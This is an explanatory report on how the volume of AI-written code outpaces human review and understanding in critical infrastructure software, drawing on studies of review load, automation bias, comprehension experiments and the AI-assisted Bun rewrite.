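# AI-written code and human oversight of critical infrastructure software

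## What is the gap between deployed code and human understanding?

Banks, hospitals, railways and power grids are critical infrastructure, services whose failure endangers lives or the economy. They run on software, and the organisations behind them expect people to check that software before it changes. AI tools now write much of the software industry's new code. Some are coding agents, AI systems that write, run and change code over many steps with little human input. Storey observes in *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (2026) that they can generate code faster than developers can read or understand it. AI tools also find security flaws in existing code, and each serious flaw needs a patch, a software change that corrects it. Once a flaw has a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of known security flaws, attackers can read about it too, so operators have reason to patch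 quickly.

The oversight gap is the difference between the code running in a system and the code that the people responsible for it can explain and predict. Explaining code means saying what each part does and why it is there, and predicting it means saying how the system will behave in new conditions or after someone changes it. Failed predictions are a practical way to find the gap. Storey's signs of trouble include a team member making a change and getting an unexpected result. The definition applies to teams because no single engineer has ever needed to understand all of a large system, but the team needs enough shared understanding to change it safely.

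### What the gap consists of

Part of the gap is code that nobody has read. An engineer may accept an agent's output because it runs, or install a vendor's update without seeing its source code.

Some deployed code was reviewed by people who did not understand it. A reviewer can read every line, find nothing obviously wrong and approve the change without knowing what would happen if two of its functions ran at the same time. This problem is hard to measure because approval records do not show whether the reviewer understood the code.

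The rest is code that people once understood, but those people have since changed jobs, retired or forgotten how it works. This part of the gap widens even when the code does not change.

The gap grows when a team deploys code it does not understand or loses people who understood the old code, and it shrinks when somebody studies or removes a neglected part. Counting lines measures the gap only roughly, because fifty lines that control when a circuit breaker opens matter more than fifty thousand that format reports.

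Comprehension debt is a related term for the understanding of code that a team has put off and will need later. Some authors call it cognitive debt. Storey uses that name for the erosion of a team's shared understanding over time, and adds intent debt, the lack of any written record of a system's goals, constraints and reasons. She describes a student team that stalled in week eight of a course because simple changes kept breaking things elsewhere. The students blamed messy code, but when she questioned them, none could explain why the team had made certain design decisions or how the parts should work together.

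### The path of a change

An ordinary software change passes through several checks between the request and daily use. *Disposable Implementations* (Treude, 2026) describes a hypothetical service whose owners want to change how it handles failed transactions. The old code contains a retry safeguard that engineers added after an incident but never documented or tested. Suppose the service belongs to a bank and the safeguard stops a failed payment from going out twice.

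The change starts as a request. The people who write and approve it should catch any wrong or incomplete requirement. This request leaves out the safeguard because the safeguard isn't documented anywhere.

Next an engineer or a coding agent writes the code, and trial runs should catch crude errors. Storey points out that a person who writes even messy code builds a partial mental model of it along the way. When a machine writes the code, people have to rebuild that understanding during review, as Werner Vogels, Amazon's chief technology officer, said according to LeadDev's *You can’t verify all the AI-generated code* (2026).

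The author then opens a pull request, which is a set of code changes submitted for approval before it joins the main code. In code review, someone else reads the changes and should catch faulty logic, security mistakes and departures from the system's design. Review also means that at least two people understand the new code. In the bank's case, a reviewer could notice that the safeguard is missing, but only one who remembers the incident will know that this matters.

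Automated tests run the code on chosen inputs and compare the results with expected ones. They should catch new faults and changes that break working functions, but they cover only the cases somebody thought to include, and nobody wrote a test for the double payment. Formal verification, a mathematical proof that code meets a written specification, can cover every input within the specification's scope. It would not have helped here either, because the specification omits the safeguard.

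Next, a manager or change board decides whether and when the change goes live. They should catch missing evidence, conflicts with other planned work, or the lack of a way to reverse the change. An approver who relies on the record of reviews and tests without reading the code adds no new knowledge of it.

In a staged rollout, operators release the change to a small part of the system first and expand the release if nothing fails. This should catch faults that appear only with real data and load, and it limits how many customers they affect. Finally, engineers monitor error rates, delays and complaints, and should catch whatever the earlier steps missed. The bank's bug may pass both stages if no payment fails in the way that triggers it during the trial. It is then a latent defect, which is a deployed bug that causes no failure until particular conditions occur.

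The change passed seven steps, but the request, the review, the tests and the approval all missed the double payment because nobody had recorded why the safeguard existed. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when several components or checks fail for the same reason. Steps that rely on the same incomplete knowledge protect a system less than the same number of independent steps would.

### Office and cloud systems, and operational technology

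The bank's payment service is an office or cloud system that handles data, and its owners can usually restart or replace it quickly. Operational technology consists of computers that control physical equipment, such as substations or railway signals. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) includes in the term programmable systems that detect or cause a direct change in the physical world, and says they are found in all critical infrastructures.

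Software changes reach operational technology more slowly than office systems. NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) notes that office systems often receive updates automatically and tolerate a reboot. In operational technology, both the vendor and the user need to test an update thoroughly, engineers deploy it piece by piece, and the owner must schedule any outage days or weeks ahead. Some equipment also needs revalidation, which is fresh evidence that it still works as required. NIST puts human safety first for these systems, whereas the main concern in office systems is the confidentiality and integrity of data.

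This caution can both narrow and widen the oversight gap. Slow change leaves more time to read each update. But operational equipment typically stays in service for 10 to 15 years, compared with three to five years for office components. The people who understood it may leave in that time. A single vendor often provides support, so the operator may never have understood the equipment. Slow patching is also a security risk, since NIST counts unpatched software among the greatest vulnerabilities, yet it warns that operators cannot always install patches promptly.

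### Why later changes need people who understand the code

In *Programming as Theory Building*, the computer scientist Peter Naur (1985) argued that the main product of programming is a "theory" in the programmers' heads, and that the program text is secondary. By a theory he meant the knowledge that lets a person do something, explain it and answer questions about it. A programmer who has the theory of a program can explain how each part corresponds to something in the world, justify why each part is as it is, and see how a new demand resembles what the program already does. The last ability matters most when a working program has to be changed, because many different edits will produce the same new behaviour and pass the same tests, but some of them will slowly ruin the design.

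Naur supported this with two examples. In one, a group of programmers had written a compiler, a program that translates code into machine instructions, and a second group wanted to extend it. The second group had the full code, the documentation and access to the first group. Even so, in several major cases it proposed additions that would have destroyed the compiler's structure and ignored facilities that the documentation discussed at length. The first group spotted the problem instantly. Other programmers later took over the extended compiler without the first group's guidance, and after about ten years the original structure was still visible, but their additions had made it useless. The other example was an industrial monitoring system of about 200,000 lines. The programmers who diagnosed its faults had worked on it full time for years and relied almost entirely on what they knew and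 on the annotated code. Operators who had only documentation and training regularly got stuck on problems that those programmers solved easily.

In Naur's view, a program dies when the team that holds its theory breaks up. A dead program can keep running and producing useful results, and the problem shows only when somebody needs to modify it. Naur thought it strictly impossible to rebuild a theory from documentation alone. Two anecdotes from his own and his colleagues' experience cannot prove that philosophical claim. They do support the weaker claim that readers learn less from good documentation than its writers expect, which is enough to make the loss of people harmful.

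Naur's account leaves out how fast a team can absorb change. Meir Lehman, who studied how large programs grow, addressed this with his law of conservation of familiarity. Under the law, as stated in *Metrics and Laws of Software Evolution* (Lehman, Ramil and colleagues, 1997), everyone who works with a system must keep mastery of its content and behaviour, and "excessive growth diminishes that mastery". The law rests on release data from three systems. *On Understanding Laws, Evolution, and Conservation in the Large-Program Life Cycle* (Lehman, 1979) reports that releases that grew by more than about twice the average became minor or major disasters, with high fault rates, poor reliability and overruns.

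Lehman's explanation was that engineers must understand each change in the light of every other change in the same release, so the effort grows at least with the square of the amount of change. Ten changes form 45 pairs that could interact, and 20 changes form 190. He also described how organisations get into trouble when small releases go smoothly, managers conclude that the team can take on more, and the releases grow until they cross the threshold.

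Lehman's familiarity law has not held up well as a law. Neamtiu, Xie and Chen (2011), in *Towards a better understanding of software evolution*, tested his eight laws on 705 releases of nine open-source programs. Only continuing change and continuing growth held for all nine. The other six laws, including familiarity, failed for some programs or depended on how the measures were defined. Herraiz (2013) reviewed four decades of such research and concluded that the laws' validity is "not universal". Lehman had conceded in *Laws of Software Evolution Revisited* that even his best case offered only about twenty data points, and he called the laws an emerging theory. But the critics mostly tested whether growth stays constant from release to release. Their studies used code, project and defect records and did not measure what the maintainers understood, so Lehman's explanation remains a plausible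 hypothesis, neither confirmed nor refuted by these tests.

Neither man was writing about AI. Lehman assumed that a large program is beyond any one person's understanding, and Storey adds that developers have long relied on inherited systems, libraries they did not fully understand and solutions copied from websites. "Most people didn't understand their codebases even before AI," the software consultant Justin Megawarne told LeadDev. What is new, in Storey's view, is how fast the gap can grow and how hard it is to notice.

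Teams might need to understand less of their code if coding agents could regenerate a component from its requirements and tests whenever it needed a change, but Treude concludes that neither published example shows this to be reliably safe or cheaper than maintenance. In one, agents replaced 86 services totaling about half a million lines, and the project had to throw away the first generated test suite because it checked nothing. In the other, an AI model rebuilt a 239-line module three times, and each version passed all 37 evaluations, but people would still have to understand the 805 lines of records that guided the work. Naur also advised discarding a dead program and solving the problem afresh, but he expected a new team to build its own theory of the program while writing it, which doesn't happen when an agent writes the replacement.

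### The argument for concern

The argument that AI-written code endangers critical infrastructure has five premises, each building on the ones before it. If each premise had a probability of 0.8 given the earlier ones, the probability that all five are true would be about 0.33. Each premise therefore needs its own evidence.

The argument starts from the premise that AI speeds up change in critical systems. Counts of the changes deployed at banks, grid operators, railways and device makers, along with the share that AI wrote, would settle this. If the number of changes stayed flat, that would count against the premise, even if the rest of the software industry sped up. Industry-wide figures are weaker evidence. In a survey of more than 1,100 developers by Sonar, a company that sells code verification, respondents put AI's share of committed code at 42%. But Christian Kästner, a software engineering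 professor at Carnegie Mellon University, told LeadDev that much of the extra output is disposable software that nobody would have bothered to write before.

The argument also requires that review and understanding fail to keep pace with deployment. Less review time per line would support this, as would engineers being unable to explain code they recently approved. It would count against the premise if teams deployed more code and their engineers could still predict its behaviour as well as before. Experiments on comprehension test the premise directly. In Sonar's survey, only 48% of developers said they always check AI-generated code before committing it, although 96% did not fully trust it. The rest may check most of the time, and a colleague may review the code later, so the figure does not measure how much code nobody reads.

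Some of the resulting bugs almost certainly escape testing, because some bugs always have. It is unclear how many do or how serious they are. The premise would be stronger if AI-written changes failed in use more often than human-written changes of similar difficulty, and weaker if they failed equally often or less. An equal rate would still leave a problem, since doubling the number of changes would double the number of bugs.

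The same bugs must also reach many systems, or the result is a series of local faults of the kind operators already handle. Evidence for this would be a flawed component found in many operators' systems, or AI models making the same mistake in unrelated programs. The premise is much weaker if separately generated programs fail in different places, or if staged rollouts regularly stop bad updates early.

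Last, the failures must happen together or be hard to repair quickly. Incident records can show how many services went down together, why, and how long recovery took, and the outages of November 2026 are the most recent candidates. Short recoveries count against the premise, as do manual procedures that keep a service running while its software is down. Quick repair depends largely on whether engineers can reverse the last change, which requires little understanding of the code. This works when that change introduced the fault. It may not work for a defect that went live months earlier and was followed by other changes, because someone then has to find the fault and know what else relies on the faulty code. In operational technology, repair may also require travel, since NIST notes that components can be isolated, remote and hard to reach.

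## Can human review keep up with the volume of AI-written changes?

Human review keeps up only if the number of changes grows no faster than the time people have to read them. Most published figures instead measure the share of new code that AI writes. According to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*, Google put its share at 25% in October 2024, 50% by the autumn of 2025 and 75% in April 2026, with human developers reviewing the code. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives a share of more than 80% for May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025.

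Each company measured its own share, and both sell AI coding tools. Companies also define the share differently. Anthropic's 80% covers lines merged into its production code, while its leaders' public estimate of 90% or more includes scripts and experiments. *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the 42% in Sonar's survey covers code that AI "generated or significantly assisted", and that nobody has measured the share for the whole industry. Fortune (2026) reported a lower figure of about 30% at Microsoft in April 2025, and cited a study in *Science* that found AI had written about 29% of recent US Python functions on GitHub, the site where much of the world's software is developed. All of these figures come from technology firms, developers in general or public code, and none comes from a utility, a railway or a hospital.

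A high share of AI-written code gives reviewers more to read only if the total amount of code grows. If AI writes 75% of the code, the total may be the same as before, or it may have quadrupled because people still write as much as they used to. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. But somebody has to review the extra code whether or not it is useful, and Anthropic says human code review has become a new bottleneck.

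### A million lines in 11 days

Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, is an extreme case. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, its creator, Sumner (2026), describes using Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to translate it from the programming language Zig to Rust. Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025. The Zig version had 535,496 lines, not counting comments. About 64 copies of Claude worked at once and wrote up to 1,300 lines a minute. After 11 days, Sumner merged a change that added just over a million lines. He estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year.

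At an assumed 400 lines an hour, one person would need about 2,500 hours to read a million lines, more than a year of full-time work. Sumner read "a lot of the code" alongside the original and does not claim to have read it all. For the rest, he relied on other copies of Claude, which looked for faults in each change, and on Bun's existing tests. Those tests make more than a million checks, and they worked on both versions because they were written in a third language.

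The rewrite introduced 19 known faults, all since fixed, and fixed 128 bugs in the old version. Most of the new faults came from lines that look the same in both languages but behave differently. In one case, the code performed a necessary step inside an assertion, a line that checks whether something is true. Someone comparing the two lines would have seen a match, but Zig ran the step in every version of the program, while Rust left the line out of the version for users. The developers' test version therefore worked while the released one failed.

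Claude Code has run on the Rust version since June 17, about five weeks after the merge. The programmer Simon Willison checked his own copy in July and concluded that the new code was running on millions of devices (Willison, 2026). So a million lines can go from an AI model into wide use without anyone reading every line. The circumstances were unusually favourable, though. The new code kept the old design, and Sumner says anyone who understood the Zig version can understand the Rust one. A new feature, by contrast, has no earlier version to compare it with and no ready-made tests.

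### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a more ordinary case, a mid-sized company that sells customer-support software to businesses. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set engineers the goal of doubling their merged pull requests within a year by using AI. The company gave the researchers records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

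The developers who adopted AI early were already more productive than the others, so a plain comparison of users and non-users would have exaggerated the effect. He and colleagues instead compared each developer's output before and after that person first used AI. They then subtracted the change over the same months among coworkers whose AI use had not changed, a method called difference-in-differences. The main analysis covered 564 developers with at least three active months, of whom 451 adopted AI and 113 never did, according to the usage logs. Output was flat in the months before adoption, which supports the view that AI caused the later rise. But developers chose when to start, and they may have changed their habits at the same time.

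The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. AI probably did not cause all of this growth. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and kept rising with use, and He and colleagues' main estimate is that these effects together multiplied output by 1.46. Two stricter methods gave smaller average effects of about 14% and 18%, neither of them significant at the 5% level. Reviewers face the whole increase, whatever its cause.

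The company also had more developers by then, so its total number of pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1. The number of reviewers grew by a factor of only 1.5, so the load on each reviewer doubled.

| Measure | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Median size of a pull request | 35 lines | 61 lines |
| Share that any person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a reviewer's written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
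| Share that an AI tool reviewed | about 19% | about 84% |
| Share merged | 91% | 85% |

People reviewed more pull requests than before. If the 89% figure held in early 2025, they reviewed about 89 of every 100 pull requests then. By April 2026, there were 310 pull requests for every 100 in early 2025, and people reviewed about 211 of them. The number that no person reviewed rose from about 11 to about 99, a ninefold increase.

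The median reviewer also approved roughly twice as many pull requests without comment as the study went on, while still commenting on about three a month. This suggests that reviews became less thorough, since the changes had grown larger and more numerous and careful readers would probably have had more to say about them. Some silent approvals may still have followed a careful reading that found nothing wrong.

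Merge times recovered only for changes that were not read closely. Among merged pull requests with a written human comment, the slowest tenth had taken about 63 hours or more from first commit (the first saved version of the change) to merging. That threshold later peaked near 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026. Overall times improved because the company sent fewer changes through this kind of review.

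He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. They looked at reverts, which undo an earlier change, usually because it caused trouble. Reverts made up a slightly smaller share of all pull requests than before. But a team that consistently reverts 2% of its changes will undo two a week when 100 arrive and about four when 209 arrive. At this company, the researchers estimate that reverts per developer rose only 1.4 times while all pull requests rose 1.8 times. The company's total number of reverts probably rose further, since it had more developers.

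Reverts also miss faults that went unnoticed or that nobody chose to undo, and the researchers had no records of outages. Bug fixes per developer rose 2.6 times, faster than pull requests overall. It is unclear from the data whether developers were repairing old mistakes or new ones. There is some evidence against new ones, because after merging an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than a new feature.

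He and colleagues regard the company as close to the best case for AI adoption, since it had an unlimited budget for the tools and many new projects. In repositories created before 2022, adopting AI raised output by only about 12%, which they could not distinguish from zero, compared with 44% in newer ones. A bank or grid operator with decades-old systems might therefore see a much smaller increase in changes. But the newer repositories also used newer technology, so the age of the code may not be the reason.

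### What happens when changes exceed reading time

A made-up example shows the choice an overloaded team faces. Suppose its reviewers have 55 hours a week to read changes and spend 30 minutes on each, so they can read 110. When 100 changes arrive each week, they have a little time to spare. Then output grows 2.09 times, and 209 changes arrive each week.

If the reviewers still spend 30 minutes on each change, the queue grows by 99 changes a week. After ten weeks, 990 are waiting, which is nine weeks of reading even if no more arrive. If they clear everything that comes in, they can spend about 16 minutes on each change. They could also read 110 changes properly each week and approve the other 99 unread.

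Larger changes leave reviewers even less time for each line. Suppose the typical change also grows from 35 lines to 61, as it did at the company above. Reviewers would go from 30 minutes for 35 lines, or about 51 seconds a line, to 16 minutes for 61 lines, or about 16 seconds a line. That is a drop of more than two thirds, although they work as many hours as before.

Real teams can hire reviewers or work longer, and some changes need only a glance. The company that He and colleagues studied found more reviewers, let careful reviews take longer, accepted more approvals without comment and let more changes through with no human review.

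### More code, but few extra releases

A review queue can protect users, because code waiting for review does no harm yet. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) offer evidence that much of the extra code is held up before it reaches users. They studied more than 100,000 GitHub developers and matched each one who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer in the same week one year earlier, to avoid comparing AI users with people who were privately using AI too.

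They estimated the combined effect of autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer and agents that work alone. With all three, developers produced 17.3 times as many lines of code, 2.8 times as many commits and 2.5 times as many pull requests, but only 1.3 times as many releases, the numbered versions they publish for others to use.

Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which each stage of production combines the output of the stage before with human effort. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the two, which means that extra code is a poor substitute for human time. With equal weights, chosen here for simplicity, the output Y of a stage is

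Y = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

where X is the code coming in and H is the human effort, both starting at 1. The exponent −3 follows from the elasticity, since (0.25 − 1)/0.25 = −3. If the incoming code doubles and human effort stays the same, output rises by 21%. If the incoming code grows without limit, output rises by at most 26%. An organisation in this position gains little from still more code unless it finds more human time or lets changes pass with less of it. That gives it a reason to weaken review.

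The small rise in releases is partly reassuring for critical infrastructure, because it suggests that people still control how much reaches users. But if pull requests grew by a factor of 2.5 and releases by only 1.3, each release may contain nearly twice as many changes. By Lehman's reasoning, almost four times as many pairs of changes could then interact. This inference is rough because developers do not merge every pull request and many online services go live without numbered releases. The study also leaves out software that firms write for internal use, which includes much of what banks and utilities run.

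Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied a setting closer to such organisations, using records of 300 million work events at 718 firms. They compared firms that adopted AI tools at different times. After firms adopted coding agents, reviews took longer and included more comments, and reviewers asked for revisions to a larger share of changes. Chen and Stratton conclude that review limits how much of the gain in coding becomes finished software.

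Chen and Stratton's data came from Jellyfish, a company that sells software for measuring engineering teams. Vendors also publish their own reports based on such telemetry, the usage data their products collect, but these reports are weak evidence. The vendor chooses the measures and can leave out inconvenient results, its customers may not resemble other firms, and it often sells a remedy for the problem it describes. Many reports also lack a comparison group, so they cannot separate the effect of AI from other changes in the same months. Chen and Stratton had a comparison group, and Jellyfish checked their paper only for confidential information. In the blog post *Agentic Code Review*, software engineer Osmani acknowledges that most of the alarming figures he collected come from company telemetry and from overwhelmed volunteers who maintain public projects.

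### Automation bias

Even a reviewer with enough time might miss a fault because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without looking for signs that it is wrong. A tool that is usually right encourages this bias. If only one change in 200 contains a serious fault, a reviewer who approves everything unread will be right 199 times, and may never hear about the fault if it stays hidden. He and colleagues cite a warning from automation research that people come to rely too heavily on machines when they cannot keep up with what they supervise.

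Overload would lead reviewers to skim all changes, while automation bias would lead them to skim AI-written changes in particular. He and colleagues compared AI-written pull requests with others by the same author in the same month, after allowing for size. After June 2025, the AI-written ones received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer from first human review to merging. They were also no less likely to receive a human review, so on these measures reviewers did not give them less scrutiny. Research summarised in the same paper found that, on GitHub more widely, people accept pull requests from agents less often than those from humans, but merge the accepted ones faster.

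The analysis compares AI-written changes with other changes from the same month, so it would not detect reviewers becoming less careful about all changes at once. By the end of the study, the company had labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-written, which left few others to compare. Review time also includes hours when the change sat waiting, and the number of comments is only a rough sign of attention. Researchers could run a better test by planting known bugs in changes, telling some reviewers that a person wrote the code and others that an AI did, and counting how many bugs each group found.

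Reviewers may also trust the AI tool that reads a change before they do, and approve the change after a quick look if the tool found nothing. The table above fits this explanation, since AI reviews became common as written human comments became rarer, but it fits equally well with reviewers having too many changes to read. Either way, fewer people would be learning how the new code works.

### Can automated checks and smaller changes absorb the load?

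One reply to these worries is that people never needed to read everything. Automated tools can check formatting, run tests and search for known kinds of error, which leaves reviewers free to consider design and purpose. The company in He and colleagues' study moved toward this approach without a visible jump in reverts, and the Bun port went much further. But the amount of code AI reviewers read does not show how many faults they catch. Osmani repeats GitHub's figure of more than 60 million reviews by Copilot, a tool GitHub sells, but this figure measures only how often people use it.

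Automated checks can limit the number of bugs, but the oversight gap can still grow because nobody on the team has read the code. The checks can also miss requirements that nobody wrote down, as in the bank's payment example.

Smaller changes also help, because a reviewer can hold 20 lines in mind more easily than 500, and a team can reverse a small change without undoing much else. But splitting a 1,000-line change into 50 pieces doesn't reduce the number of lines to read, and it may hide how the pieces work together. Small changes also became less common with AI use at the company that He and colleagues studied. The share of pull requests with ten lines or fewer fell from 31% to 22%, and the lines that each developer changed in a month rose about 2.4 times.

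A more promising approach is to allocate reviewers' time by risk. Osmani argues that how much review a change needs depends almost entirely on how much it could break. He and colleagues advise organisations to decide in advance which changes can skip human review and to track the code that people no longer read. They also recommend setting targets for depth of review as well as output. In the worked example, reviewers could spend 30 minutes on each of the 110 riskiest changes and leave the other 99 to machines.

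Sorting changes by risk is difficult because many are neither clearly safe nor clearly risky, and a small edit to a shared component can affect programs that its author has never seen. Someone who knows the system has to judge which parts depend on which. Rationing review therefore works best where the team still understands the system well, but that understanding becomes harder to keep up to date as people read fewer changes.

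## Do developers understand less of the code that AI writes?

Developers understand somewhat less of the code they generate with AI than of the code they write themselves, according to a small experiment from 2026. A second experiment found that people who use AI learn less about the programming tools they work with. But a larger trial found no sign that AI-assisted code is harder for other developers to change. All three used short tasks and AI tools simpler than the coding agents of 2026, so they are better evidence that an effect exists than of its size.

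### Finding errors in one's own code

*The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) studied 35 students, academics and professional developers on three small Java programming tasks: removing the line break at the end of a text, turning percentages into grades, and calculating invoices. Each participant wrote the code for one task by hand, used an AI chat assistant for another, and only read the description of the third. The researchers varied which task went with which method, so that an easy task would not favour one method. Participants revised any solution that failed a set of tests.

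The experimenter then planted errors in the code, such as a plus sign changed to a minus or a number that was off by one. Without AI or any other tools, participants looked for four errors in their own code, four in the code they had produced with AI, and five in a ready-made solution to the third task. They did not know about the search beforehand, so they had no reason to study the code unusually closely.

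| Measure | Self-written | Generated with AI | Unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors found | 88.5% | 80% | 66.9% |
| Average length of search | 2 min 3 s | 2 min 33 s | 4 min 8 s |
| Estimated time per error found | 32.5 s | 41.6 s | 87.2 s |
| 95% confidence interval | 27.0–39.3 s | 34.4–50.1 s | 72.2–105.2 s |

The estimated times come from a statistical model that adjusts for task, order and programming experience. Participants needed 21.7% less time per error in self-written code than in generated code, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 38%, so the true difference could be substantial or close to zero. They needed 52% less time per error in generated code than in unfamiliar code, and this difference is much more certain, with an interval from about 40% to 62%. Someone who prompts an AI, reads its answer and fits it into a program evidently learns a good deal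 about the code.

AI also cut the average programming time from about 25 minutes to about 15. The search for errors took only 30 seconds longer, so participants still saved most of that time. But they missed 20% of the errors in generated code, compared with 11.5% in their own. In a payment system or a signal controller, the harm from one missed error can far outweigh the ten minutes saved.

Memory explained part of the difference. Participants said they found 59% of the errors in self-written code because they remembered the original, compared with 34% in generated code. Memory fades, so the advantage of writing code by hand may shrink within months.

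Participants who kept more of the assistant's code and copied more of the task description into their prompts took longer to find each error, although Oertel and colleagues had not planned this analysis. Many participants did not notice a difference in their understanding; 18 of the 33 who rated it gave both pieces of code the same rating. Ten admitted that they had checked the generated code only superficially.

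The assistant in this experiment answered questions in a chat window, whereas a coding agent does much more of the work itself. Oertel and colleagues cite a study of 54 students by Balepur and colleagues. Students who built a website with an agent could answer far fewer questions about their own code than those who used a chatbot. Oertel and colleagues also cite a study by Alakmeh and colleagues, which found no major difference in comprehension between people with and without AI. That study had only 21 participants, however, and those who let AI steer them struggled.

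### Learning less on the job

To understand a program, an engineer also has to know the tools it relies on. In research for Anthropic, Shen and Tamkin (*How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, 2026) tested how AI affects learning such a tool. They gave 52 regular Python programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a library of ready-made code for running several jobs at once. None had used Trio before. A randomly chosen half had an AI assistant that could write the full solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

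The AI group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.010). Shen and Tamkin give the gap as 17%, and Techzine's *AI coding tools hinder skill development, research shows* reports averages of 50% with AI and 67% without, but 4.15 points is about 15% of 27. The AI group was not significantly faster on average, but everyone in it finished, while four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time.

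The gap was widest on debugging questions, which asked participants to find and diagnose errors. Shen and Tamkin think this is because the group without AI ran into more errors and had to solve them alone. The AI group scored lower at every level of experience, and more than half of the participants had programmed for at least seven years.

Some people learned well with AI, depending on how they used it:

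| Use of the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
| Had AI write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Asked a few questions, then handed over the work | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Relied on AI to find and fix errors | 4 | 24% | 31 min |

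These groups are tiny, and participants chose their own approach, so the more curious or capable ones may have picked the better methods. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) found a similar split among 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, using records from 2018 to 2025. Among most users, those with stronger signs of AI-style practice tended to improve more slowly, but this was not the case for users on the rosters of two elite competitions. The study is observational, so the reason may be that weaker learners turned to AI more often.

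Developers' own accounts are mixed. Most of the junior developers interviewed for *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026) said that learning through AI tends to be shallower than learning by reading and trial and error. But in a survey of 331 Microsoft developers, *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (Choudhuri, 2026), about 37% described doing work that had previously been beyond them, and developers said they had learned new skills with AI.

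### Can other developers change the code later?

Developers often have to change code that someone else wrote. *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this is harder when the code was written with AI. The study had 151 participants, nearly all professional developers. Some added a feature to a Java web application, with or without AI. The researchers then randomly assigned these solutions to other participants, who had to extend them without AI.

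The new developers worked about equally fast on both kinds of code and produced code of similar quality. The small differences were not statistically significant, and further analysis suggested that any benefit from AI was "at most small and highly uncertain". The lead author works for CodeScene, which developed the quality score used in the study, but the result for working time does not depend on that score. A bigger limitation is that the trial took place in late 2024, before coding agents were common, so it cannot show whether code that an agent writes largely alone is equally easy to change.

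This null result is compatible with Oertel and colleagues' finding, because the new developers were unfamiliar with the code whether or not AI had helped to write it. AI-assisted code can therefore be as readable as any other while its author knows it less well. The team then loses part of the author's advantage over a newcomer, which was large in Oertel and colleagues' experiment.

### How teams put off understanding

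Comprehension debt builds up over weeks or months, so a one-hour experiment cannot capture it. Researchers can capture it with interviews and diaries, although these depend on what people choose to report.

For *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026), Lyu, Williams and colleagues interviewed 20 people who build coding agents at 12 organisations, then surveyed 80 others. One interviewee said that a week's changes had grown from a few hundred lines to 10,000 or 20,000, and that people had started to give up reading them. The code could also be hard to follow because agents added new versions of a function without removing the old ones. Some developers put off understanding the code even though they knew the risk. One said, "I know there is a landmine in the AI-generated code," but felt unable to stop and deal with it.

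Students had similar experiences. *Comprehension Debt in GenAI-Assisted Software Engineering Projects* (Ahmad, 2026) analysed 621 diaries from 207 students who spent eight weeks building apps in teams at Karlstad University in Sweden. Some accepted AI code that worked, then later found that they could not modify it. Others received code that did not fit because the AI had no access to the rest of the program. Some relied on AI so heavily that they stopped working through errors themselves, and some lacked the knowledge to notice when its answers were wrong. But some students used AI to learn, for example by rewriting generated code until they understood it.

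Practitioners describe the same delay between accepting code and having problems because they don't understand it. *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 sources, mostly articles by software professionals. In these accounts, nobody notices the lack of understanding while the code works and the tests pass. It becomes a problem when someone has to change the code or repair it during an incident. One source says a ten-minute fix can become a four-hour investigation if nobody understands the system, though this is an illustration, not a measurement.

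These studies show how comprehension debt arises but not how common it is. All of Lyu and colleagues' interviewees built AI agents, and three quarters worked at large technology companies. Ahmad did not test what the students understood or count how many fell into each pattern. Tavantzis and colleagues searched for phrases such as "cognitive debt" and "loss of understanding", which would mainly turn up sources by people who were already worried. Storey, who co-wrote the review, had popularised "cognitive debt" in a blog post, and many of the sources were responding to her.

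In Lyu and colleagues' survey of practitioners, only 54% rated handing maintenance back to AI as an effective solution, while 84% approved of having agents stop and ask a person when they lack necessary knowledge. Several sources in the review by Tavantzis and colleagues recommend a comprehension gate, a rule that nobody may merge a change until someone can explain it, including how it could fail.

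### Finding the person who knows the code

When software fails, engineers often look up who last changed the faulty part. Version-control systems, which keep a program's history, record this for every line. Researchers also use these records to calculate a project's truck factor, the smallest number of developers whose departure would put it in serious trouble.

Wheeler (2026), in *The Substrate Collapse*, argues that AI undermines both uses. Both depend on the assumption that whoever added the code understands it, which was usually reasonable when people had to write code themselves. Now the record looks the same whether someone studied an agent's code, skimmed it or merged it unread. One of Lyu and colleagues' interviewees had not written a line of code in six months but had probably submitted more than 100,000 lines. Anyone relying on the record would assume this person was an expert on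 all of that code.

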